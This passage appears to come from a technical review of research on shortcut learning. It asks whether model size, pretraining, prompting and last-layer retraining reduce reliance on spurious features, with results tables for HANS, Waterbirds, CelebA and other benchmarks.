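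It's less clear why size helped on only two of the four tasks. The number of counterexamples doesn't explain it, because Waterbirds had the fewest and the lipstick task had the most. The image networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes many kinds of bird, so their pretraining may have been more relevant to birds than to hair colour or lipstick.

Class imbalance is another possible explanation. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that larger pretrained models generally do better on the worst group, but only with a suitable form of class balancing, which evens out the labels (blond and not blond, for example) and doesn't require group labels. In CelebA, people who aren't blond outnumber blond people by almost six to one, and Pham and colleagues didn't correct for this. In MultiNLI the labels are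 already balanced. But class balance can't be the whole explanation, because size helped on Waterbirds even though landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

The choice of balancing method also matters. When LaBonte and colleagues trained the model on examples from the smaller class more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell sharply as training went on. They think the model overfits to the few pictures of blond men, which are repeated many times in training. Discarding examples from the larger class worked better on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, where it removed many of the rare pictures of landbirds on water.

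Even where larger models do better, training with group labels can help much more. Pham and colleagues got 39.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ordinary training, compared with a published result of 84.6% for a method that focuses training on whichever group has the highest loss. They recommend larger pretrained models when the groups are not labelled.

### A threshold on HANS

The MultiNLI result above concerns negation words. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) examined word overlap in *Generalization in NLI*. They fine-tuned ten pretrained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%. They used two training programs, one from a widely used library and one they wrote.

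| Model | Parameters (millions) | MultiNLI, own program | HANS, own program | HANS, library program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tiny | 4.4 | 67.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT mini | 11.3 | 76.3% | 52.3% | 51.0% |
| BERT small | 29.1 | 78.4% | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| BERT medium | 41.7 | 80.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| BERT base | 110 | 84.0% | 69.0% | 54.0% |
| BERT large | 340 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 72.0% |
| RoBERTa base | 125 | 87.5% | 77.7% | 73.1% |
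| RoBERTa large | 355 | 90.0% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| ALBERT base | 11 | 84.2% | 69.2% | 66.6% |
| ALBERT large | 17 | 85.5% | 70.5% | 70.6% |

From BERT tiny to BERT medium, accuracy on MultiNLI rose by more than twelve points while accuracy on HANS hardly changed. HANS accuracy then rose sharply in models larger than BERT medium. At least in small models, better general accuracy doesn't automatically reduce reliance on the shortcut.

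The model size at which the jump occurs depends on the training program. With the researchers' own program, it occurs between BERT medium and BERT base, and with the library's, between BERT base and BERT large. Switching programs changed BERT base's score by 15 points, more than the nine points that separate BERT base from BERT large under the researchers' own program. The four smallest BERTs also come from a separate release than the other two, so differences in pretraining could account for some of the jump between BERT medium and BERT base under the researchers' own program.

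The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on shortcuts. ALBERT reuses the same weights in several layers, so it does a lot of processing with few parameters. ALBERT base has about as many parameters as BERT mini but scored 17 points higher on HANS. RoBERTa base did about as well as BERT large with little more than a third of the parameters, perhaps because it was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Bhargava and colleagues also note that this particular RoBERTa model may happen to be better than others of its kind.

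The pattern for word overlap differs from the one Pham and colleagues found for negation, where performance on the worst group improved steadily as pretrained BERTs grew. The two experiments used the same task, but the negation shortcut had more counterexamples, about one in 140 training pairs, compared with about one in 540 for word overlap by the higher of the two published counts. Smaller models may be unable to learn anything from so few counterexamples, although negation may also just be an easier shortcut to overcome.

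All of these models are small by current standards, and newer ones still learn shortcuts from fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three language models, already trained to follow instructions, on four classification tasks. They subtracted each model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, split the difference into components, and discarded the smaller ones. One task, CivilComments, is to spot toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as Muslims or women. There, discarding the components shrank the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The models had evidently learned a way to do the task that didn't depend much on the shortcut. The experiment did not compare model sizes, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

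### Misleading examples in a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In this setting, larger models have often relied more on shortcuts.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes, and two of those eleven use correct but misleading examples. In one of the two, Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and decides whether taking it was the right decision. The prompt contains ten solved examples in which people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost, so judging a bet by its outcome gives the same answers as judging it by its odds. In the final question, the two methods give different answers. For example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and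 a 6% chance of earning $5, and he happens to win. He would lose $46.70 on average, so the right answer is no.

Small models performed at chance, but above a certain amount of training, models began to score below chance, most clearly those from DeepMind and Anthropic. These models had become good enough to learn a pattern from the examples in the prompt, but they learned the wrong one. A similar problem occurs in fine-tuning, where pretraining can make the shortcut easier to learn along with the intended feature.

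The other task, Repetitive Algebra, gives the model nine solved equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, then a new equation whose answer is 39. In several model families, larger models did worse because they tended to copy the most recent answer. Other families improved with size.

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts planted in their prompts, in both classification and information extraction, and that they could pick up a shortcut that appeared only once in the examples.

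But the trend can reverse. Google's large PaLM models first got worse at Hindsight Neglect as size increased, then much better. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found such a recovery on six of the eleven prize-winning tasks. GPT-4 also did well on Hindsight Neglect. All ten examples in the prompt fit the shortcut, so GPT-4's preference for the intended question must have come from earlier training. It is unclear whether size, data or later fine-tuning was responsible. Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found this on 115 benchmark problems, though that study wasn't about shortcuts.

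These results have limited bearing on fine-tuning, because a prompt with ten examples gives a model very little evidence and the model can't memorise exceptions in its weights. They do show that a model can be better at finding patterns without preferring the right one.

### Parameters, text and training time

A "larger" model may have more parameters, more pretraining text or a longer pretraining run, and many comparisons don't separate these. McKenzie and colleagues rank models by total training computation, which grows with all three. Pham and colleagues compared ResNets that differ in number of parameters but were trained on the same set of photographs. In their main comparison, Warstadt and colleagues kept the size of the RoBERTa models fixed and varied the pretraining text from 10 million to 1 billion words.

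Longer pretraining may make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points during pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning on instructions it did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in a version of OLMo with seven billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

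Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. Small changes to the weights then have a large effect on predictions, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model knew.

The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped when the rate began to fall, which suggests that the number of tokens may matter less than how pretraining ends. A low learning rate during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, even among models that fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. Rofin and colleagues caution that the link between the pretraining learning rate and forgetting is partly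 correlational, and most of their models had only one to three billion parameters.

Both papers measure lost accuracy on other tasks, such as commonsense questions, but neither measures reliance on a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues assumed that BERT kept its knowledge of syntax during fine-tuning but didn't use it for entailment. If a model with longer pretraining forgets more, it might lose some of the knowledge it needs to reject the shortcut, and so rely on the shortcut more despite its better start. None of these studies tested this.

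None of the shortcut experiments discussed here tests every combination of several model sizes and several amounts of pretraining data. McKenzie and colleagues come closest, having tested Anthropic's models at several sizes and one size at several points in pretraining, but only with prompts. Springer and colleagues varied size and pretraining data independently. They pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. But they measured how well the models predicted text, rather than whether the models used shortcuts.

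Researchers could answer the question by fine-tuning a grid of models like Springer and colleagues' on data with a known number of counterexamples. HANS would probably be the wrong test for most of these models, since the BERTs with fewer than 42 million parameters all scored close to 50%. Warstadt and colleagues' simpler grammatical tasks would be more likely to show a difference.

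## From 2021: Vision models and biased training data

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, larger image networks relied less on the background in Waterbirds only if they were pretrained, and the pretraining used ImageNet's labelled photographs. From 2021, vision researchers could start from models pretrained on much broader data, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify pictures without fine-tuning by comparing each one with a short description of each class. Used this way, it isn't trained on the task's training data, so it can't have learned a shortcut from that data.

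Full fine-tuning usually makes such a model more accurate on ordinary data but less robust. To measure how much robustness remains, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models that other people had fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same objects. None had effective robustness above 1.80% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles ImageNet. The largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

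They think the difference depends on whether the shifted data contain anything new. Suppose that 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the test photographs reverse these proportions, every kind of test picture also appears in training, and they call the shift "in-support". If the training photographs were all taken by day and the test photographs at night, the shift is "out-of-support". Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with failures under out-of-support shifts but not in-support ones, so it won't stop a model from exploiting a bias in its training data.

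### A theorem about starting weights

The rule comes from a theorem about logistic regression, a model with a single layer. The model multiplies each input *x* by weights *w* to get a score and answers +1 or −1 depending on the sign. Training minimises

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−*y* *w*·*x*))

over the training examples, where *y* is the correct label. Each update adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights. If the inputs never vary in a certain direction, no update can move the weights in that direction, and the starting weights survive there. The theorem states this as

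final weights = a part fixed by the training data + the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the data

An invented example with two weights makes this concrete. The first input is +1 if the intended feature is present and −1 if it is absent, and the second input does the same for the shortcut. In training the two always agree, so the only inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Nine labels in ten match the features and the tenth is wrong. (The theorem requires some errors of this sort, because with perfect labels the weights would keep growing forever.)

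Every update changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Their sum changes until the model gives the usual label a probability of 90%, which happens when the sum reaches ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Starting weights (intended, shortcut) | Final weights | Score when only the intended feature is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.1 | 0 (a coin toss) |
| 2, 0 | 2.1, 0.1 | 2 (follows the intended feature) |
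| 0, 2 | 0.1, 2.1 | −2 (follows the shortcut) |

All three models fit the training data equally well, and only the starting weights determine what they do when the features disagree.

Now suppose the training data contain all four combinations. The intended feature, as the model detects it, matches the label 80% of the time, the shortcut matches it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The best weights are then ln 4 (about 1.4) for the intended feature and ln 9 (about 2.2) for the shortcut, so the model follows the shortcut when the two disagree. Training reaches these weights from any starting point, so pretraining makes no difference.

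The theorem assumes that training runs until the loss stops falling, which matters for real networks. If only a few examples separate the two features, the difference between the weights changes very slowly, and a model whose training stops early will keep much of its starting preference.

It also treats the inputs as fixed, which is part of why the loss is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. A deep network computes its own features, and pretraining can improve them. If pretraining raised the reliability of the intended feature in the last example from 80% to 97%, its best weight would be about 3.5. The model would then follow the intended feature, even though the training labels and the shortcut were unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the rule holds for deep networks.

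### Four artificial shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. For each alteration, they trained one vision transformer from scratch and drew the baseline from versions of it saved at different points in training. They then fine-tuned two pretrained transformers of the same size, CLIP and AugReg.

| Shift | Ordinary data | Shifted data | Anything new? | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
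|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half the pictures have a colour that goes with their class, the rest a random one | All tints random | No | Close to zero |
| Class frequency | 500 classes are common, 500 are rare | The reverse | No | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tints | Yes | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Yes | Substantial |

Only the first row tests a shortcut, and it's an easy case for a model without pretraining. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so hundreds of thousands had a random tint. Even if pretraining cut the number of counterexamples a model needs by a factor of a hundred, models with and without pretraining would both have more than enough.

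Two gentler ways of fine-tuning, training the final layer first and starting from the classifier that CLIP builds from class descriptions, didn't help with the misleading tint. Very light fine-tuning, with small updates or few passes through the data, preserved some effective robustness, but the resulting models were generally less accurate on both ordinary and shifted data.

The researchers then looked at natural shifts. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted collection and used it to split each collection into pictures that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and pictures that couldn't. On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and cartoons, pretraining helped far more with the pictures that couldn't, even after they adjusted for how hard the pictures were.

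Only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 pictures in ImageNet-R counted as plausible ImageNet pictures, so the evidence is thinner than the size of these collections suggests. ImageNet-V2 also fits the rule poorly. The classifier placed 8,080 of its 10,000 pictures outside ImageNet's range, yet pretraining gave very little effective robustness on those either. The authors suggest that these pictures look so much like ImageNet's that models fail on them for other reasons, for example because more of them are hard to recognise.

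### Hair colour from 64 photographs

If pretraining enables a model to handle unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning data must be free of the shortcut but need not be varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. They used worst-group accuracy to measure performance under distribution shift, and found that CLIP fine-tuned on the whole dataset had very little effective robustness compared with models trained from scratch.

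They then made a dataset of 64 pictures of women. Half were real CelebA photographs, and the other half were the same photographs after an image-editing model had changed the hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. The researchers kept only the changes inside the hair region, so nothing else about a person could predict the label.

CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was accurate and had high effective robustness. Fine-tuning on the full dataset of more than 160,000 pictures had not achieved this. Models trained from scratch on edited pictures also became robust, but they needed many more pictures to reach comparable accuracy. A set of 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well.

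We would expect this from the theorem. Gender doesn't vary in a dataset of women, so fine-tuning provides no direct evidence about how to treat men, and the starting weights have more influence on how the model treats them. The pretrained model did better on men than models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on women. However, someone with only 64 pictures couldn't choose the training settings as the researchers did, by trying them on 32 sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 pictures.

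### Do the language results fit?

Tu and colleagues had found that pretraining reduces reliance on a shortcut when the training data contain a few counterexamples. Taken strictly, the rule of thumb predicts no benefit in that case, because the counterexamples are already in the training data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that a dataset with very few counterexamples is close to one with none, so the test is almost out-of-support and a pretrained model can extrapolate better from the few counterexamples it has. They cite their own experiment with tinted pictures, in which they varied how often the tint matched the class. The effective robustness of pretrained models stayed close to zero except at the highest setting, where the tint matched the class in 90% of the pictures and effective robustness was higher. They still expect the benefit to be limited and don't think pretraining removes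 the underlying bias.

The theorem doesn't imply this, though it is a reasonable guess. In the theorem, a direction is either present in the training data or absent. If we add ten pictures with only the intended feature to the first invented example, nine of them labelled +1, the final weights become 2.2 and 0 from any starting point, whether there are twenty or twenty million other training examples. Pretraining can therefore help with a few counterexamples only through something the theorem leaves out, such as better features or training that stops early.

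HANS also fits the distinction poorly because its short template sentences look quite unlike most of MultiNLI. A gain on HANS may therefore partly reflect better handling of unfamiliar sentences.

More surprisingly, the theorem allows pretraining to help when the training data contains no counterexamples to the shortcut, because every test example on which the shortcut fails is then new. Such a training set is as biased as possible, so "pretraining doesn't fix dataset biases" can't be true in general. For example, pretraining helped RoBERTa base, which usually followed the grammatical feature even when the word "the" predicted the label perfectly.

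But as the table of invented weights shows, the starting weights can favour either feature, and in practice they often favour the shortcut or don't favour the intended feature strongly enough. Most of the pretrained models that Tu and colleagues tested fell to about 50% on HANS when the training pairs most similar to HANS were removed. The same thing happens with images. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, which is worse than guessing, compared with 73.8% when the training data included the usual 5% of counterexamples.

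Another reason for the disagreement is the choice of measure. Tu and colleagues reported plain accuracy on the challenge set, and pretraining can raise this accuracy a lot while effective robustness stays at zero.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained each network twice, once on clean data in which the shortcut didn't predict the label and once on skewed data in which it matched the label in 127 of every 128 pictures. They tested both versions on clean data. The table shows error rates for ResNet-18, a small image network, with and without ImageNet pretraining. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the shortcut was a faint handwritten digit in the corner.

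| Task | Pretrained, clean data | Pretrained, skewed data | From scratch, clean data | From scratch, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 7.1% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with digits | 4.1% | 11.3% | 6.7% | 35.1% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 5.9% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 21.4% |

On Waterbirds, the skew added about 16 points of error to the pretrained network and 30 to the one without pretraining. On CIFAR-10, it added 7 and 28 points, respectively. Pretraining helped a lot on data that contained a few counterexamples, and better accuracy on clean data accounts for only a small part of the benefit.

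On CelebA, though, pretraining hardly mattered, which agrees with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' findings on that dataset. With a milder skew, where 15 of every 16 pictures followed the shortcut, both CelebA networks had an error of 11.3%. On Waterbirds, the pretrained network still had a much lower error, 8.5% against 26.9% without pretraining. ImageNet contains many birds and many objects like those in CIFAR-10, but it has no classes for hair colour. Pretraining may therefore help most when it has taught the network something close to the intended feature.

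### The network often knows the intended feature

A network that misclassifies waterbirds pictured on land may have learned nothing useful about birds, or it may recognise the bird but give more weight to the background. To distinguish these explanations, Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds networks on images of the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
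|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.6% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background was removed, even the network that had never seen a counterexample recognised the birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. It seems to process the two mostly independently and then add the results, much like the two-weight model above.

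When the researchers reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut, it made the same kind of mistake by relying on the bird, so it showed no particular bias toward backgrounds.

If the right features are there and only their weights are wrong, changing the final layer should be enough. The method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
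2. Freeze everything except the final layer.
3. Train a new final layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied this to networks trained in several ways. On Waterbirds, a new final layer raised worst-group accuracy after ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO, which uses group labels throughout training to reduce the loss on the worst group, scored 90.6% by itself and 90.0% with a new final layer. On all six of their image and text tasks, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a new final layer. The special methods seem to improve how networks weight features much more than they improve the features themselves.

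The Waterbirds networks had started from ImageNet weights, so some of the information they encoded about birds presumably came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining greatly affected how well a new final layer could perform, while strong regularization, which penalises complicated solutions, made little difference on most tasks. Networks with better ordinary accuracy also tended to have better worst-group accuracy after the final layer was replaced. Using a more modern pretrained network, ordinary fine-tuning and a new final layer, the researchers reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

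But the features don't come entirely from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also used artificial pictures with a simple handwritten digit in the top half and a harder item, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label, the network relied on it entirely and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. The researchers could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy using the network's last internal features. They could also tell cars from trucks this way when the digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training pictures.

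Replacing the final layer has the usual limitation that someone must know the shortcut and collect balanced data. It also complements pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested both on satellite images, where a model must handle images from later years than its training data and from regions that are rare in that data. Each method helped on its own, and combining them helped most. Pretraining and a new final layer corrected the model's errors on mostly different images.

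Shortcuts can affect a network's earlier layers as well as its final one. In experiments by Tsoy and Konstantinov, training only the final layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error in fine-tuned networks, so the remainder came from damage to earlier layers. They also did the reverse, training the final layer on heavily skewed data and the rest of the network on clean data for the same task. On CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, this produced almost none of the extra error.

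### Shortcuts that come from pretraining

Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts that a model trained from scratch wouldn't have. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues (2022), who pretrained a model on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned model was still highly sensitive to a tennis ball in the picture, unlike a model trained only on CIFAR-10.

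In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied gender as a shortcut that models could inherit from pretraining. They pretrained one network to tell men from women in CelebA, an extremely biased starting point, and three others to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned all four to recognise eleven other attributes, using 1,024 photographs each time, and compared how often the models wrongly reported each attribute in women and in men.

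The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the others on four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased on the other seven. It inherited more bias when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. More fine-tuning data reduced the inherited bias, and the choice of pretrained network stopped mattering after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

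Wang and Russakovsky then tried to remove inherited bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up only 20% of the people with eyebags. A network pretrained without labels, with a method called MoCo, falsely detected eyebags far more often in men than in women. The researchers changed the mix of fine-tuning photographs but kept the test the same. They measured performance as the probability that the model ranks a random photograph with eyebags above a random one without them.

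| Women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data | Extra false reports for men | Ranking performance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as the test) | 46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 |

The first step cut the gap by two-fifths with no visible drawback. Giving more weight to the existing photographs of women with eyebags, instead of collecting new ones, also narrowed the gap but by less, leaving 17 points at the 40% setting. With only 128 fine-tuning photographs, the mix had to change more to have an effect.

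Salman and colleagues had found that inherited bias can survive fine-tuning on data that don't contain it. Wang and Russakovsky think the results differ because the earlier experiments froze some of the network's layers, while theirs trained all of them. The theorem suggests another explanation. CIFAR-10 has hardly any tennis balls, so the model can't learn to ignore them during fine-tuning, whereas CelebA has many men and women both with and without eyebags. If that's right, fine-tuning data can override an inherited shortcut only if the shortcut appears in them, and people are unlikely to include one that has nothing to do with their task.

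### Fine-tuning can undo a good start

The theorem also implies that if early training gives a model a preference for the intended feature, later training on data without counterexamples shouldn't remove it. But in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the preference disappeared almost immediately.

The researchers laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 picture, using a different texture for each of the ten classes. In the first phase of training, they varied how often the texture matched the picture's class. At a match rate of 10%, which is chance, the texture carried no information about the class. In the second phase, every network trained on pictures in which the texture very reliably indicated the class. Each test picture had a texture from the wrong class. The figures are averages over two small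 networks and three runs.

| Texture matched the class in early training | Correct before second phase | Correct after one epoch | Followed the texture before | Followed the texture after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 55.8% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 99.4% |

After 48 epochs, all the networks classified every test picture by texture, regardless of their early training. Updating a deep network on one picture also changes how it responds to others, so it can lose a preference even if the data never contradict it.

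The first phase was very modest pretraining. It used the same ten classes as the second, and even the best networks classified fewer than a third of the conflicting pictures correctly before the second phase began. A network that has learned from millions of varied pictures might keep its preference for longer. The speed of the loss also varied. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, where a texture had matched in only 25% of the early pictures, one small network still classified 63.3% of the conflicting pictures correctly after an epoch of biased fine-tuning, compared with 3.2% when the texture had always matched from the start.

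Park and colleagues also tested broad pretraining more directly by freezing existing models and training only a new classifier on their features. They used six pretrained models, including DINOv2 (which learned from unlabeled pictures) and a version of CLIP, with raw pixels for comparison. On average, the classifiers got 56.9% of the conflicting pictures right when the texture was uninformative, 44.9% when it matched in 75% of the training pictures, and 11.4% when it always matched. Making the texture fainter raised the last figure to 28.2%, so the preference depends partly on how conspicuous the shortcut is.

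Accuracy fell sharply even though the biased data affected only the new classifiers, not the features beneath them. In the experiment by Tsoy and Konstantinov, a biased final layer had done little harm. This is likely because the rest of their network was learning the same task from clean data, where the shortcut was unnecessary, so it could learn to ignore the shortcut. A broadly pretrained model must support many tasks, some of which depend on texture. Both the object and the texture are easy to read from its features, and without counterexamples, nothing in the training data determines which of the two the new classifier should use.

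## From 2021: Large language models after prompting and post-training

RoBERTa large, the biggest model in the HANS experiments so far, has 355 million parameters. Many newer language models have billions, and people often use them without fine-tuning, by describing the task in a prompt. Like CLIP without fine-tuning, a prompted model can't have learned a shortcut from the task's training data. But fine-tuning can still teach shortcuts to these newer models, in one case to a model with 70 billion parameters.

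### One model before and after fine-tuning

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa large with prompting alone and then after fine-tuning. RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words during pretraining, so they gave it the premise, a question mark, a hidden word and then the hypothesis. They compared the probabilities of "yes" (entailment), "maybe" (neutral) and "no" (contradiction) as the hidden word. They then fine-tuned the model with the same prompt on between 16 and 512 examples per label.

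The table shows results for three tasks, each followed by a challenge set in which word overlap is misleading. The fine-tuned models were trained on 512 examples per label. The QQP and PAWS figures are F-scores and the others are accuracies.

| RoBERTa large | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
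| Prompt and fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Prompt and fine-tuning with a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no prompt | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on MultiNLI by 33 points but lowered it on HANS by 8 points. On the HANS overlap pairs, accuracy fell below 10% when the correct answer was "no entailment" and reached 100% when it was "entailment".

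The prompted model did as well as it did on HANS because it hadn't learned to treat overlap as a sign of entailment, not because it was especially good at the task. It scored 62.6% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, and 51.1% on MultiNLI, where guessing among three labels gives 33%.

Going by the published counts, the 1,536 MultiNLI pairs used for fine-tuning would contain between one and three counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on all of MultiNLI, without a prompt, it scored 77.1% on HANS. So HANS accuracy seems to fall and then rise as the training set grows. That makes sense if a few hundred pairs are enough for the model to learn the shortcut, but it needs hundreds of counterexamples to learn when the shortcut fails. Utama and colleagues also varied the number of passes through the data and got similar results, so they attribute the results to the amount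 of data rather than the length of training.

Their remedy is a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

loss = α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ (weight − pretrained weight)²

Here α and λ control the strength of the penalty, and the ordinary loss gets more weight towards the end of training. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and about a third of the drop on PAWS, but lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. Freezing the lower 18 layers worked slightly better on HANS (61.6%) but lowered MultiNLI accuracy to 76.5%.

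Utama and colleagues describe the problem as forgetting, but the experiment doesn't show that RoBERTa lost any knowledge of grammar. RoBERTa could have kept that knowledge but relied too much on a heuristic, much as Kirichenko and colleagues' image networks still recognised the birds but gave too much weight to the background. The penalty would help in either case.

### Newer models on HANS

Newer models show much the same pattern, with prompted models doing better on HANS than fine-tuned ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MultiNLI. Kannangara and Dutta (*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, 2026) tested a much smaller Qwen model trained by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's predictions. Min, Yang and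 Wein (*When Does Meaning Backfire?*, 2025) tested GPT-4o by prompting alone and quoted figures for ChatGPT-3.5 from two other groups, one for each test. The BERT figures used for comparison come from *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in training data.

| Model | Training on the task | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS pairs where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Fine-tuning | 84.6% | 52.4% | 9.5% (overlap pairs only) |
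| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Distillation | 81.9% | 51.7% | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 69.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 92.8% | 72.2% | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | None (prompt only) | 89% | 75% | Not given |
| GPT-4o | None (prompt only) | 91% | 82% | Not given |

Llama 3.1 8B is better than RoBERTa large on MultiNLI. Yet it correctly classified only 39.2% of the HANS pairs on which the shortcut fails, compared with the 48.2% that Rajaee and colleagues measured for RoBERTa base, which has about one sixty-fourth of the parameters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because RoBERTa trained on all of MultiNLI and so saw many more counterexamples. Gao and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Still, billions of extra parameters and far more pretraining text did not make up for these differences.

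Kannangara and Dutta's results also suggest that the amount of task data matters a lot. Their version of distillation adds paraphrases of each training pair and gives more weight to pairs on which the larger model's predictions stay stable. With this method, the small Qwen model scored 53.2% on HANS after training on 5,000 MultiNLI pairs and 66.2% after training on 50,000, while its MultiNLI accuracy rose by less than four points. By the published counts, the smaller set would contain three to nine counterexamples and the larger set 33 to 93. More data also improves a model in other ways, so the extra counterexamples may not explain the whole gain.

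It would be tempting to conclude from the table that prompting is simply safer than fine-tuning. But GPT-4o differs from the fine-tuned models in size, pretraining data and later training, and only the experiment by Utama and colleagues compares the same model before and after. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models in the table are small by the standards of 2026, so none of these scores describes today's strongest systems.)

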